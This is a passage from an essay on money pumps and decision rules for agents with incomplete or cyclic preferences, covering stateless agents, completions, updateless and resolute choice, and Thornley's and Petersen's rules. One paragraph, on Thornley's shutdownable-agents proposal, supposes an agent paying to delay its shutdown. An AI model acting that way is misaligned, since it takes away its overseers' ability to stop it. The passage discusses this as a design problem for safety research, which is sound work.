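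This rule is itself a completion in which A and B are tied. Both could score 0, with A+ and B+ at 1 and A- and B- at −1. The souring pump fails too, because the agent won't give up B for A-.

However, the first swap has to be free. An agent that considers A and B tied won't pay even a cent to exchange them, so a small fee would keep it from reaching A+. Wentworth and Lorell suggest giving an agent a small bid-ask spread, so that it exchanges tied items only for some extra incentive, and they say this makes no practical difference. Here it would matter, because the agent would refuse a plain swap of A for B and miss A+. Without a spread, a dealer can keep the agent swapping A and B indefinitely, which wastes time even if it costs no money.

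Thornley's result still holds if the agent starts with the same option in both pumps. Suppose it holds A each time and a dealer offers B. In one pump it has to accept to reach A+, and in the other it has to refuse to reach B+. The agent sees the same offer in both cases, so it ends up with a dominated option half the time, whatever its rule.

If one pump is more likely than the other, the designer can reduce the probability of a dominated result below 0.5, but only to a limited extent. With probabilities of 0.6 for the A+ pump and 0.4 for the B+ pump, an agent that always chooses B gets a dominated result 40% of the time. Thornley also warns against minimising this probability for its own sake. Suppose that A- is worth $90, A is worth $100 and A+ is worth $101. Choosing A- leads to A+ with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves the agent with A-. Choosing A- gives a dominated result 40% of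 the time, and choosing A does so 60% of the time. But choosing A- yields $96.60 on average, while choosing A always yields $100. The preferences in this example are complete, so Thornley takes the lesson to be about the value of commitments in general.

### Unknown future offers

Wentworth replies to the first objection that even a far-sighted agent may not know which trades it will get to make. He suspects that small decision trees make incomplete preferences look better than they are, because they omit most trades and so treat those trades as impossible. In a world with many more possible trades, an agent would more often benefit from having a ranking ready. He adds that the agents in Thornley's counterexamples are indifferent to completing their preferences, and that none prefers to leave its preferences incomplete.

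Thornley's answer is to treat the uncertain future as a lottery. That leaves open whether a chance of A+ makes B worth accepting. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the agent can swap B for A+. If it accepts B, it ends with A+ on heads, which is better than A, and with B on tails, which is incomparable with A. One commenter argued that the agent should accept because it might do better and can't do worse.

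Thornley rejects the general principle because it produces a cycle, which can be shown with two lotteries on the same coin. The first gives B- on heads and A+ on tails, and the second gives A- on heads and B+ on tails. The principle ranks B above the first lottery, because B is better than B- and incomparable with A+. Similar reasoning ranks the first lottery above A, A above the second lottery, and the second lottery above B.

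He also thinks the principle is implausible in ordinary cases. Someone torn between accountancy and music might reasonably stay torn after learning that choosing music carries a small chance of ending up in accountancy with an extra dollar of salary. The designer of a stateless agent can't avoid the question, because the acceptance rule has to specify what the agent does when A+ might follow B.

### Drawing the ranking once

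Wentworth and Lorell make the random draw as soon as the contract is signed. This timing is crucial for an agent that starts each session afresh. Suppose the agent instead drew a new ranking at the start of each session, placing B above A+, between A and A+, or below A with equal probability. In one session it might rank B highest and swap A+ for B. In the next it might rank B lowest and swap B for A. It would then have gone from A+ to A, a sure loss, even though its ranking in each session was a legitimate completion.

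A dealer can repeat each offer until the agent accepts, just as with an agent that accepts at random. The agent takes three sessions on average to swap A+ for B, and another three to swap B for A. If the agent will pay $1 to trade A for A+, the dealer then makes that trade and starts again, so the agent loses $1 about every seven sessions.

So the designer has to draw the ranking once and store it with the acceptance rule. This doesn't give the agent a memory of its trades, because the ranking stays the same whatever the agent does. If several copies of the agent trade from the same account, they all need the same ranking. Otherwise a dealer can give one copy B for A+, and then give another copy A for that B.

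The randomized pizza contract happens to be safer than this because its two possible rankings differ only in whether pepperoni is above anchovy or tied with it. Redrawing the ranking could change how often the pair accepts pepperoni, but it could never lead from pepperoni back to anchovy. Redrawing is dangerous when one draw allows a swap and another allows a return to something worse.

Eric Danan's *Randomization vs. Selection* (2010) reaches a similar result for people who choose at random whenever they have no preference. If they systematically do this between incomparable options, the resulting decisions can together lose them money. They can avoid the loss by deliberately selecting one of the options. Choosing at random costs them nothing when they are indifferent between the options.

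### Arbitrary but consistent choices

*Choices without preferences* (2025), an article in *Psychological Review*, makes a related case for choosing arbitrarily and then being consistent. It separates an agent's preferences from the policy the agent uses when those preferences don't settle a choice, and it defends two kinds of policy. Under a conservative policy, the agent keeps the status quo unless it prefers something else, much like the strict-improvement rule. Under a coherently arbitrary policy, the agent may choose between incomparable options without a reason, but it must treat that choice as a precedent for later ones. For example, an agent that prefers A to A- and has chosen B over A must later choose B over A-.

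The supplement to *Choices without preferences* compares such policies by simulation. Each simulated trader holds two goods, and each good has two qualities scored between 0 and 1. A trader prefers one good to another only if the first scores at least as high on both qualities and higher on at least one. In each of 50 rounds, the trader can swap one of its goods for a new, randomly drawn one. The simulation gives identical offers to pairs of traders with different policies and counts how often one trader's goods are clearly better than the other's. It repeats each comparison a million times.

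They tested a random policy, a status quo policy and a coherently arbitrary policy whose first choices were random. The random policy did worst. It often left a trader clearly worse off than either alternative, never beat the coherently arbitrary policy, and beat the status quo policy only 0.24% of the time. The other two performed almost equally well. The coherently arbitrary trader was clearly better off than the status quo trader 0.34% of the time and never clearly worse off.

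The researchers think the 0.34% probably comes from pairs of swaps that are an improvement only together. Suppose a trader holds goods scored (0.8, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.6). It could swap the first for (0.4, 0.8) and the second for (0.9, 0.4). The trader has no preference about either swap, because each raises one quality and lowers the other. But after both swaps, (0.9, 0.4) beats the original (0.8, 0.3), and (0.4, 0.8) beats the original (0.3, 0.6). A status quo trader refuses both swaps and misses this improvement.

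The coherently arbitrary policy lost its advantage when the traders could forget. With a 1% chance per round of losing each precedent, the status quo trader sometimes came out ahead, and with a 10% chance it came out ahead far more often. A stateless agent keeps no precedents, so for such an agent the simulation's coherently arbitrary policy becomes the random one.

A completion avoids this by making all the arbitrary choices before trading starts. The supplement suggests a version of the coherently arbitrary policy that remembers only two numbers, the lowest and highest weight the trader might give to the second quality, and narrows the range with each choice. A designer could instead pick one weight within the range at the outset, so that the agent needs no record of past choices. If both qualities count equally, the agent in the example will accept both swaps, because the first raises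 its total from 1.1 to 1.2 and the second from 0.9 to 1.3. With some other weights, it would refuse one of the swaps and miss this gain as well.

### What a completion gives up

Under the original vetoes, no accepted swap could make John or David worse off. Under the contract, both men gain on average, but they will sometimes swap an anchovy pizza for a pepperoni one that David likes less.

A completion also makes the agent pay for things it didn't originally prefer. If one of the agent's two rankings values a mug at $3 and the other at $7, a completion might set the value at $5. The agent can then trade at prices it used to refuse, but buying the mug for $5 is an improvement on only one of its rankings. A value of $4 or $6 would be just as defensible and would lead to different trades.

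According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), many decision theorists hold that an agent can rationally have incomplete preferences as long as they could be coherently completed. On this view, the agent doesn't have to adopt such a completion.

Gaps in a person's preferences sometimes contain information. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the usual way of collecting human preference data for training AI systems, in which people must pick one of two answers and can't say that they are incomparable. Someone with two competing aims may then appear to reason badly even if they are fully rational. A designer who fills in a person's missing preferences runs the same risk, because the finished ranking doesn't show which preferences came from the person and which were arbitrary.

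In other cases the designer wants the gaps. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training AI agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long, so that they don't resist shutdown. Such an agent may prefer one way of spending an hour to another, but it has no preference between an hour and a day. A completion would have to rank the two. If it ranked the day higher, the agent would have a reason to pay to delay shutdown, which the proposal is meant to prevent.

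## Choosing the whole policy in advance

A completion protects an agent by changing its preferences. An agent could instead keep its preferences and choose a whole policy, which specifies how it responds to everything it might observe. A stateless agent observes only its current holding, the offered item and the price, so its policy is an acceptance rule. The agent or its designer works out where each rule would lead, given the likely offers, and picks the rule with the best result. Updateless choice means always acting on the policy that looks best from a fixed starting point, whatever has happened since.

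### Wei Dai's proposal

The idea comes from Wei Dai, a contributor to LessWrong. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which receives an input containing all its memories and sensory data and must return an output. The algorithm considers the programs that might describe the world, estimates how each would run if the algorithm returned a given output for this input, and returns the output with the highest expected utility. It does not revise its beliefs when the input arrives. According to the online *Timeline of decision theory*, the post appeared on 13 August 2009 and did not yet use the name "updateless decision theory".

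Dai applies the algorithm to a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. An AI has $100 and someone tosses a coin. On heads, the AI is asked for its $100. On tails, it receives $10,000 if a reliable predictor concludes that it would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying gains the AI nothing. Dai's algorithm still pays, because a policy of paying leaves the AI with either nothing or $10,100, an average of $5,050, while refusing always leaves it with $100.

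This first version chose its answer to each input separately, which can go wrong when the value of one answer depends on the others. Suppose two copies of an agent are shopping for the same owner at the same time. One can buy a left glove and the other a right glove, for $1 each. The pair is worth $10, but a single glove is worth nothing. If each copy expects the other to refuse, each does best to refuse too. An agent that compares whole policies would choose to buy both gloves, because that earns $8, while buying one loses $1 and buying neither earns nothing.

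Dai made this change in 2010, in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formal statement of the revised algorithm. Let f be a map from inputs to outputs, let E be a possible history of the world, and let M(f, E) be the probability of that history if the agent carries out f. The agent picks the f with the highest expected utility,

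EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E),

where the sum runs over all the histories. This calculation doesn't use the input. When an input arrives, the agent just gives the answer that the best f assigns to it.

### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen had already developed a similar idea in his theory of resolute choice, in which an agent sticks to its plan even when it would have chosen differently without one. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (Jaffray, 1998) explains this theory as cooperation between a person's present and future selves. The future selves might simply obey the present self, or they might reach a compromise with it.

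In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen describes updatelessness as an informal version of resolute choice. But the two differ in an important way for an agent without memory. The philosopher Adrian Piper argues in *McClennen on Resolute Choice* that commitment depends on memory. To act on an earlier plan, an agent must remember how the plan compared with its alternatives and still recognise that it ranked the plan higher. If the plan has several steps, the agent must also know which one it has reached.

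An updateless agent doesn't need to remember its policy. It can work the policy out again at every offer and get the same result, as long as its preferences, starting beliefs and way of breaking ties never change. McAllister notes that storing the policy only saves the agent from repeating the calculation.

The agent also doesn't need to know which step it has reached, because its policy assigns an answer to each observation. But it can't follow a plan to refuse an offer the first time and accept it the second time if the two offers look the same.

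### The souring and sweetening pumps

The souring and sweetening pumps each have two offers, first B for A and then A- or A+ for B, so there are four policies for each pump:

| Offer of B for A | Second offer | Result of the souring pump | Result of the sweetening pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Refuse | A | A |
| Refuse | Accept | A | A |
| Accept | Refuse | B | B |
| Accept | Accept | A- | A+ |

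In the souring pump, the agent rules out the last policy because it prefers A to A-. It has no preference between A and B, so it may choose any of the other three. In the sweetening pump, it rules out the first two policies because it prefers A+ to A, and it may choose either of the others. If it sticks to the policy it chooses, it avoids sure losses and missed sure gains without having to rank B against anything.

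But the agent must use the same policy in every session. One acceptable policy for the souring pump is to refuse B but accept A- when holding B. This policy is harmless by itself, because an agent that refuses B is never offered A-. Suppose, however, that the agent chooses its policy again in each session and breaks ties at random. In the first session it might choose to accept B and refuse A-, so it takes B. In the second it might choose to refuse B and accept A-, so it takes A- and suffers a sure loss, although it followed an acceptable policy each time. Redrawing a ranking in every session causes the same problem. To prevent it, the designer can list the policies in a fixed order and have the agent always use the first acceptable one.

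An agent that doesn't know which pump it faces can still avoid both kinds of failure by accepting B, refusing A- and accepting A+. It then ends with B in the souring pump and A+ in the sweetening pump. An agent that ranks B between A and A+ would make the same choices.

But the agent may not have a reason to choose this policy over always refusing B. This policy leads to B or A+, depending on the pump, while always refusing B leads to A for certain. The agent prefers A+ to A but can't compare B with A. Thornley and his commenter disagreed about this kind of lottery, and the agent's preferences among the items alone don't determine how it should compare the two policies.

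### What the guarantee assumes

Petersen calls resolute choice the easiest way to guarantee that an agent with incomplete preferences never takes a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. He omits the formal proof because the agent, by construction, never carries out a plan that looked worse than another at the start. He spends most of the article on agents that don't commit to a plan in advance, for which he proposes a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality.

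The guarantee assumes that the agent can compare policies well enough to rule out the bad ones, and that it has beliefs about which offers it will receive. If those beliefs are wrong, the policy that looks best at the start may do badly.

Suppose A is worth $100 to the agent, B is worth $95 and A+ is worth $110. If the agent thinks there is an even chance that a dealer will offer A+ for B, swapping A for B looks worth $102.50 on average, so the best policy is to accept. If the real chance is one in ten, the swap is worth only $96.50. The agent then loses an average of $3.50 each time it swaps A for B, and without memory it can't find out that it was wrong.

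An updateless agent can still learn from evidence it remembers, because its policy can depend on that evidence. In another of Dai's examples, an AI is given the list of earlier draws and predicts the colour of each ball drawn from an urn that starts with five red and five white balls. The best policy is to give red a probability equal to the share of red balls left, as an ordinary Bayesian would.

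We can calculate how much that list improves the AI's predictions. The AI's score for each draw is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up, so a perfect score is 0. With the list, the AI scores −7.98 in total, whatever the order of the draws. Without it, the AI can't tell the draws apart, so its best fixed prediction is one half, which gives a total of −10.

### Cyclic preferences and best lotteries

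With cyclic preferences, there may be no best policy to choose. In the version of the three-item pump where only the last swap costs money, the agent starts with A and can swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A-. Depending on when it stops, it ends with A, C, B or A-. It prefers C to A, B to C, and A to both B and A-, so for every policy there is another that leads to something it prefers.

Gustafsson discusses a more permissive rule for such cases, which excludes an option only if the agent prefers some alternative both to that option and to everything that option beats. This rule excludes A-, because A- beats only B and the agent prefers A to both A- and B. It allows A, B and C.

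This rule doesn't protect an agent that reconsiders at every step. Such an agent may set out to get B, but once it has B, only B and A- are available. It prefers A- to B, so it pays for the last swap. An updateless agent still compares all four outcomes, so it never takes A-. But it might stop at B, which is a sure loss because it prefers the A it started with. To prevent this too, the designer would have to exclude every policy that leads to something worse than the starting item, which leaves only keeping A or stopping at C.

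The decision theorist Peter Fishburn showed that an agent with cyclic preferences can still have a best choice if it may choose a lottery. His approach uses a number d(x, y) for how strongly the agent prefers x to y, with d(y, x) = −d(x, y). To compare two lotteries, we average d over independent draws of one item from each. The agent prefers the first lottery if the average is positive.

Suppose the agent's three preferences are equally strong, so that d(A, B), d(B, C) and d(C, A) are all 1. The best lottery gives each item a probability of one third. Compared with getting A for certain, this lottery is better by 1 when it yields C, worse by 1 when it yields B, and equally good when it yields A. The average difference is 0, as it is when the lottery is compared with B or C, so the agent doesn't prefer any other lottery over these items to this one.

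If the preferences differ in strength, the best lottery gives each item a probability proportional to the strength of the preference between the other two. With d(A, B) = 1, d(B, C) = 2 and d(C, A) = 3, it gives A a probability of 1/3, B 1/2 and C 1/6. Any finite set of outcomes has at least one lottery that no other beats. This follows from the theorem that guarantees a safe mixed strategy in games such as rock-paper-scissors.

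The remedy works only until the lottery is drawn. If it yields B, the agent again prefers A but has to keep B. Even when the three preferences are equally strong, an agent that starts with A has a one in three chance of ending with B, which is a sure loss. A designer who mainly wants to avoid sure losses would do better to have the agent keep A or stop at C.

The agent also has to make its random draw in advance and store the result, rather than randomize at each offer. Suppose it swaps A for C with probability 2/3, swaps C for B with probability 1/2, and always refuses A-. If each offer comes once, it ends up with each item with probability 1/3, but a dealer who keeps repeating the offers will get it to B every time.

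Gustafsson uses an endless series of offers to show that even a blameless agent may have to miss a gain. Choosing the stopping point by lottery doesn't help, because moving every possible stopping point one offer later always improves the lottery. Gustafsson objects that any stopping point would be arbitrary, even after a googolplex of offers, and that the agent would want to continue when it got there. An updateless agent wouldn't reconsider, but its designer would still have to choose an arbitrary stopping point.

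### The absent-minded driver

Even an agent with complete preferences and correct beliefs can do badly if it can't tell two situations apart. The standard example is the absent-minded driver, which the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced. The driver does best by passing the first exit, which is worth 0, and taking the second, which is worth 4. Driving past both is worth 1. The exits look identical, and at the second exit the driver can't remember having passed the first.

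A driver with memory continues at the first exit, turns off at the second and earns 4. Without memory, the driver must follow the same policy at both. Always turning off earns 0 and always continuing earns 1. But suppose the driver continues with probability p at each exit. The chance of turning off at the second exit is p(1 − p), and the chance of passing both is p², so the average payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

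The expected payoff is highest when p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Randomizing therefore helps, but the driver still earns only a third as much as a driver with memory. An updateless agent can find this policy only if its possible outputs include "continue with probability 2/3". If each input has to lead to a definite action, the agent can earn at most 1.

The fixed starting point matters too. Suppose the driver has adopted the best policy and, on reaching an exit, stops to reconsider. The driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two thirds of the time, so the probability that this is the first is 3/5. If the driver takes that probability as given and looks for the best p to use from here on, the calculation is

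(3/5)(4p − 3p²) + (2/5)(4 − 3p),

which is highest when p = 1/3. But a driver who reasons like this at both exits earns only 4(1/3) − 3(1/9) = 1 on average. The 3/5 depended on having used the old policy to get this far, and the new policy would have changed it. An updateless driver avoids this mistake by comparing policies only from the start of the journey.

A stateless agent has the same problem if a dealer makes an identical offer twice and the agent should accept only the second. Suppose the first offer is a fraud that leaves the agent with nothing, the second is worth $4, and keeping the item is worth $1. The agent does best to accept each offer with probability 1/3.

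The driver's case also shows a limit to Petersen's guarantee. In his framework, a plan can specify a different choice at every point in the decision tree. A stateless agent can't follow a plan that requires different choices at two points it can't tell apart, so it may miss a sure gain even when it follows the best policy available to it.

### Finding a good policy

Comparing every policy quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible offers grows. An agent that might face 30 different offers and can accept or refuse each has 2³⁰ policies, or about a billion. Jaffray raises the same objection to choosing a complete strategy at the start, and adds that people may be unable to stick to a strategy they no longer consider best.

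The usual shortcut, working backwards from the last choice, works only if the agent can tell the choices apart. For the absent-minded driver, it gives the plan of continuing at the first exit and turning off at the second. The driver can't follow this plan without knowing which exit is which.

Jaffray looks for less demanding forms of resolute choice for people whose attitudes to uncertainty don't fit expected utility theory. His simplest proposal is that each future self should rule out any decision that belongs only to dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another does at least as well whatever happens and sometimes does better. Ruling out these decisions is enough to stop money pumps, because an undominated strategy never includes paying to return to an earlier position.

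However, decisions that are each part of a good strategy can combine into a bad one. Suppose someone will toss two coins, and an agent can bet on the second after seeing the first. A correct bet pays $10. If the agent declines to play, it gets $11 when the coins match and $1 when they don't. Always betting on heads is undominated, because it pays $10 if the coins land tails and then heads, when declining would pay $1. Always betting on tails is undominated for a similar reason. But betting on heads after heads and on tails after tails pays $10 when the coins match and nothing otherwise, which is always $1 less than declining pays.

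To prevent such combinations, Jaffray assigns several sets of probabilities to the events and finds the best strategy for each set. All of these strategies are undominated, and the selves choose only among them. He also considers selves with limited patience, which accept a strategy only if it is not too much worse than the best one they could otherwise get. These selves may find no strategy that they all accept.

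A stateless agent follows whatever rule it has, so its designer doesn't need to persuade its future selves to follow the policy. But the designer still has to avoid combining answers from different policies, as the souring pump showed.

### Acting against a preference

Gustafsson's main objection to resolute choice is that it can require an agent to do something it prefers not to do. This happens in the pump that catches cyclic agents with foresight, in which a dealer offers A-, B and C in turn for A and stops at the first acceptance. The agent can avoid taking A- in three ways:

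- It can keep A, but then it has to refuse C at the last offer, although it prefers C to A.
- It can end with C, but then it has to refuse B at the second offer, although it prefers B to C.
- It can end with B, but then it has to refuse A- at the first offer, although it prefers A- to B.

Gustafsson considers it irrational to act against a preference that takes account of everything the agent cares about. The agent may have had a good reason to adopt the plan, since following it is better than paying for A-. But by the last offer, the agent is no longer at risk of paying for A- and is choosing only between A and C.

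Gustafsson also rejects other explanations of why a resolute agent might keep A. One is that the agent changes its preferences when it adopts the plan, but then it seems to admit that something was wrong with the old ones. Another is that the agent cares about keeping to its plans or about not being pumped. He replies that the lost chance to keep A for free is a sunk cost by the time this would matter.

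Or perhaps adopting the plan makes the agent unable to depart from it, like Odysseus tied to the mast. Gustafsson answers that this adds an option the original problem didn't include. If we add that option, we can also make it costly enough that the agent won't choose it.

This last answer has less force against a designer, who really can set the agent's rule before the dealer arrives. Writing the rule takes effort, but the losses it prevents may far outweigh that effort. Gustafsson's conclusion about rationality could still be right, because the rule protects the agent without making its preferences any more reasonable. The rule can also make the agent worse off. If it forbids swapping A for C, the agent will refuse C even when no other offer is coming and the swap would be an improvement.

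Defenders of resolute choice can also reply that acting against a preference is sometimes worthwhile. In counterfactual mugging, the agent would rather keep its $100 once the coin has landed heads, but agents that pay do better on average. The comparison is imperfect because the predictor in counterfactual mugging rewards the agent for being willing to pay, while nobody in the money pump rewards the agent for refusing C at the last offer.

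A better reply for incomplete preferences is that an agent can follow its plan unless it prefers to depart from it, which Gustafsson calls the Conservative Approach. This is enough to avoid the souring pump. An agent that has planned to swap A for B and stop there can refuse A-, because it doesn't prefer A- to B. The approach doesn't help with the cyclic pump, because there the agent does prefer to depart from its plan.

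Gustafsson accepts that his objection about acting against a preference doesn't apply here. His remaining argument, from separability, is that departing from the plan wouldn't be irrational either. That is a reason not to require every rational agent to follow its plan, but a designer could still build an agent that does.

### Preferences about ambiguity

A resolute agent may have to act against a preference even if its preferences aren't cyclic. For example, many people would rather bet at known odds than at unknown ones, and such preferences can be complete and transitive. Jaffray gives an example with an urn that contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone tosses a coin before drawing a ball. Betting on black after heads and yellow after tails wins with probability 1/3, whatever the proportions.

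Suppose this plan pays $2 in any case, plus $100 for a win. The agent can instead take a ticket that wins in the same cases but adds only $1, so the plan pays $1 more whatever happens. But once the coin has landed, the plan leaves the agent with a bet on black or yellow at unknown odds, and the agent would rather bet on red, which has a known chance of 1/3 but no bonus. If the agent foresees this at the start, it expects that starting the plan would lead it to bet on red, so it takes the ticket and gives up $1 for certain.

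*Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson 2026) shows that the problem is much more general. Let H be the claim that a fair coin lands heads, and let U be a claim with unclear odds, such as that there is life on other planets. The agent prefers betting on H to betting on U, and also prefers betting against H to betting against U.

Suppose the agent learns whether the two claims match, meaning both are true or both are false. If they match, a bet on H pays the same as a bet on U, and a bet against H pays the same as a bet against U. If they don't match, a bet on H pays the same as a bet against U, and a bet on U pays the same as a bet against H. If the agent then still prefers betting on H to betting on U, it must also prefer betting against U to betting against H. So the agent loses at least one of its original preferences whether or not the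 claims match.

A dealer can exploit this. Let X be the bet the agent originally preferred and Y the other, and suppose the agent holds a slightly worse version of X. Once it learns the news, whatever the news is, it will want to swap its bet for Y. At the start, it would rather pay a small sum than end up with Y, so it pays the dealer to withhold the news, although it could have kept its bet for free by refusing every offer.

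An updateless agent refuses every offer. It keeps its bet because, judged from the start, keeping it is better than paying or ending with Y. But after hearing the news, it has to refuse Y even though it now prefers Y to its bet. An agent with incomplete preferences can escape the souring pump just by declining a swap it has no preference about, but that isn't enough here.

Elga and Gustafsson's main argument assumes that the agent predicts its later choices and takes them into account. In an appendix, they use a similar pump against agents that treat each trade as their last and against agents that ignore the chance that they will abandon their plans. They refer readers to earlier criticism of resolute choice, including Gustafsson's, rather than offering a new argument against it.

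## What memory saves and what it costs

A stateless agent that holds B and is offered A- can't tell whether it gave up A to get B. An agent with a record of its trades can tell, so it can refuse A- if it once had A and otherwise consider it. The rules philosophers have proposed for using such a record differ in how much the agent must store and whether it must also foresee later offers.

### Refusing anything worse than a past option

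Under Thornley's rule, an agent never settles on an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. In the souring pump, the agent turns down A when it takes B, so it later refuses A-. It doesn't have to rank B against A or A-, and an agent that has owned B all along can still take A-.

The rule also helps with the series of offers in which Gustafsson's cautious agent pays a dollar to keep A: A less $1, A less $2, B, and B less $1. An agent with Thornley's rule won't take A less $2 after turning down A less $1, or B less $1 after turning down B. If it refuses the first offer, it can therefore end up only with A or B, and it has no reason to pay a dollar to avoid either.

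Resolute choice can require an agent to act against its preferences. Thornley argues that his rule never does, provided the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which offers are coming, and can reason backwards from them. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between X and Y. The rule would conflict with the agent's preferences only if it ruled out X for being worse than A but allowed Y, even though the agent preferred X to Y. By transitivity, Y would then also be worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would not have turned down A for a choice between two options it liked less.

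Suppose an agent can always keep what it holds, accepts every strict improvement, and otherwise follows Thornley's rule. Its holding is then never worse than anything it has turned down. An offered item that improves on the holding can't be worse than a past option, because the holding would then be worse than that option too. So the rule never blocks a strict improvement, and it prevents every sure loss even if the agent knows nothing about later offers.

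The record can be short. An agent that has turned down both A and A- needs to store only A, since anything worse than A- is also worse than A. The record never needs more entries than the number of items in the largest set of mutually incomparable items. If swaps cost money, each entry must also include the agent's balance at the time, so that the agent can tell what it has spent since.

### One improvement from every starting item

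The agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A should record only items it has given up. Suppose it holds A and the dealer first offers B, which it refuses. If the record also included refused offers, the agent could not then take C, because it likes C less than B. It would miss an improvement on A just because the dealer had offered B first.

With a record of items given up, the agent makes one paid swap from any starting item:

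- From A, it pays $1 for C and then refuses B, which it likes less than A.
- From B, it pays $1 for A and then refuses C, which it likes less than B.
- From C, it pays $1 for B and then refuses A, which it likes less than C.

A stateless agent with two banned swaps also avoids the loss, but it can trade up from only one of the three items. In a circle of n items where the agent ranks only neighbours, the agent with a record can make n − 2 swaps from any starting point. It refuses the next swap because that would leave it with an item worse than the one it started with.

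The argument that the rule never conflicts with a preference doesn't apply to these preferences, because they are cyclic. An agent that has swapped A for C refuses B although it prefers B to C, so it is open to Gustafsson's objection to acting against a preference. The agent must also keep its record for as long as it trades with the dealer. If an operator wipes the record after every trade, the dealer can again collect $3 per lap.

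### The Caprice Rule

Thornley's rule about past options doesn't guarantee that an agent will gain. In the sweetening pump, an agent that holds A can refuse B without breaking the rule, and it then misses out on A+.

His Caprice Rule is broader because it compares whole series of trades. It represents the agent's preferences with several rankings, as with John and David and their pizzas. The agent must not make a series of trades if another available series leads to something that is at least as high on every ranking and higher on at least one. It may choose arbitrarily among the remaining series. This implies the rule about past options. It also implies a matching rule that the agent doesn't settle on an option if it will be able to get a strictly better one later. In the sweetening pump, the agent accepts B because it knows that A+ comes next.

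The Caprice Rule requires memory as well as foresight. Once the agent has swapped A for B in the souring pump, it can end only with B or A-, and it prefers neither to the other. To rule out A-, the agent must still count keeping A among the available series, although it can no longer do so. So it needs to remember either the options it passed up or the series it accepted at the start. With that record, it can safely choose at random between incomparable options.

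One commenter objected that the rule just completes the agent's preferences slowly, since every arbitrary choice adds a constraint on later ones. Thornley partly agreed, but pointed out that the preferences become complete only after the agent has faced a wide enough range of choices, which may take a very long time or never happen.

### Dynamic Strong Maximality

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen proves guarantees for a related rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, which builds on Richard Bradley's Strong Maximality. In Bradley's example, a teacher ranks Ann above Bob and Bob level with Carol, but doesn't rank Ann against Carol. If the teacher has one prize to give, Strong Maximality eliminates Bob because Ann is better, then eliminates Carol because she is level with Bob, leaving only Ann. A rule that eliminated only students ranked below someone else would also have allowed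 Carol.

Petersen applies this test to plans. At each point, the agent finds the remaining plans that Strong Maximality accepts. It then rules out any that it liked less, at an earlier point, than another plan available then, and picks any plan that is left. In the souring pump, an agent holding B could either keep it or trade it for A- on its current preferences. But at the start it could have kept A, which it prefers to A-, so it keeps B. The second step chooses only among plans that are already acceptable, so it never makes the agent act against a preference.

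How well the rule works could depend on how the agent plans, so Petersen considers naive, sophisticated and resolute choice. A resolute agent is safe because it sticks to its original plan, so he gives formal proofs only for the other two. A naive agent picks the plan that currently looks best, assumes it will carry the plan out, and reconsiders at every step. If it knows all the offers, a plan it accepts now stays acceptable as it proceeds, and any plan it accepts later would have been acceptable earlier. It therefore never takes a sure loss or misses a sure gain. With uncertain offers, the same consistency holds as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. This condition would fail if a predictor decided whether to fill a box with money by predicting what the agent would do on seeing it full.

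A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and works backwards from them, but it can't predict what it will do at a later point where it has no preference. Petersen uses a procedure from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which the agent solves the problem once for each way the later choice could go and then picks the solution it likes best. He shows that an agent using this procedure with Strong Maximality alone can still miss a sure gain. With Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent stays consistent even in cases like the filled box.

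For these guarantees to hold, the agent has to know which plans were open to it earlier, so it needs to store the decision tree and its path through the tree, not just a list of past items. It also has to know the upcoming offers or have probabilities for them.

Petersen also addresses the worry that the record gradually completes the agent's preferences, which he calls trammelling. This would defeat Thornley's shutdown proposal, which depends on gaps in those preferences. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water, both equally far away. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict which one it will reach, but it could have chosen either. In his view, the mule hasn't gained a preference, and neither has an agent that carries out an arbitrarily chosen plan.

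This reply doesn't cover options the agent never thought of. Suppose it gave up A for B and then unexpectedly has to choose between B and A-. It will always keep B, as if it preferred B to A-. For such cases, Petersen proves that the agent's preferences don't become more complete if no new options appear. If new options appear, the number of mutually incomparable options limits how much more complete the preferences can become, so some gaps remain however long the agent trades.

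### Two ladders

No acceptance rule lets a stateless agent match all of this. Neither Thornley nor Petersen gives the following argument, which uses only six items and the loop theorem.

Let A1, A2 and A3 be three items, each better than the one before, and let B1, B2 and B3 be another three of the same kind. The agent can't compare any A with any B. It may meet either of two dealers:

- The first finds the agent with A2 and offers B1 for it, then A3 for B1.
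- The second finds the agent with B2 and offers A1 for it, then B3 for A1.

An acceptance rule can capture both gains only if it allows the swaps from A2 to B1 and from B2 to A1, as well as the improvements that follow. A stateless agent can follow such a rule because it sees a different holding in each case. By contrast, in the version of Thornley's two pumps where the offers look identical, any rule fails half the time.

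Suppose the rule also allows the agent to pay a cent to move up one step on either ladder. A third dealer can then lead it around a loop:

A2 → B1 → B2 → A1 → A2.

The swaps between ladders are free, and the agent pays a cent for each of the other two. It then has A2 again but is two cents poorer, so the dealer can repeat the loop. No scores fit all four swaps, because they would have to satisfy s(B1) ≥ s(A2) > s(A1) ≥ s(B2) > s(B1).

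Refusing to pay isn't enough to protect the agent. If it makes the first three swaps for free and the dealer then stops, it ends up with A1 when it could have kept A2. To prevent this sure loss, the designer must forbid at least one of those three swaps. But forbidding any of them makes the agent miss a sure gain with some dealer. For example, if the rule forbids swapping B1 for B2, the agent misses a gain whenever a dealer offers exactly that swap. So every stateless rule for these six items either allows a sure loss or misses a sure gain with some dealer.

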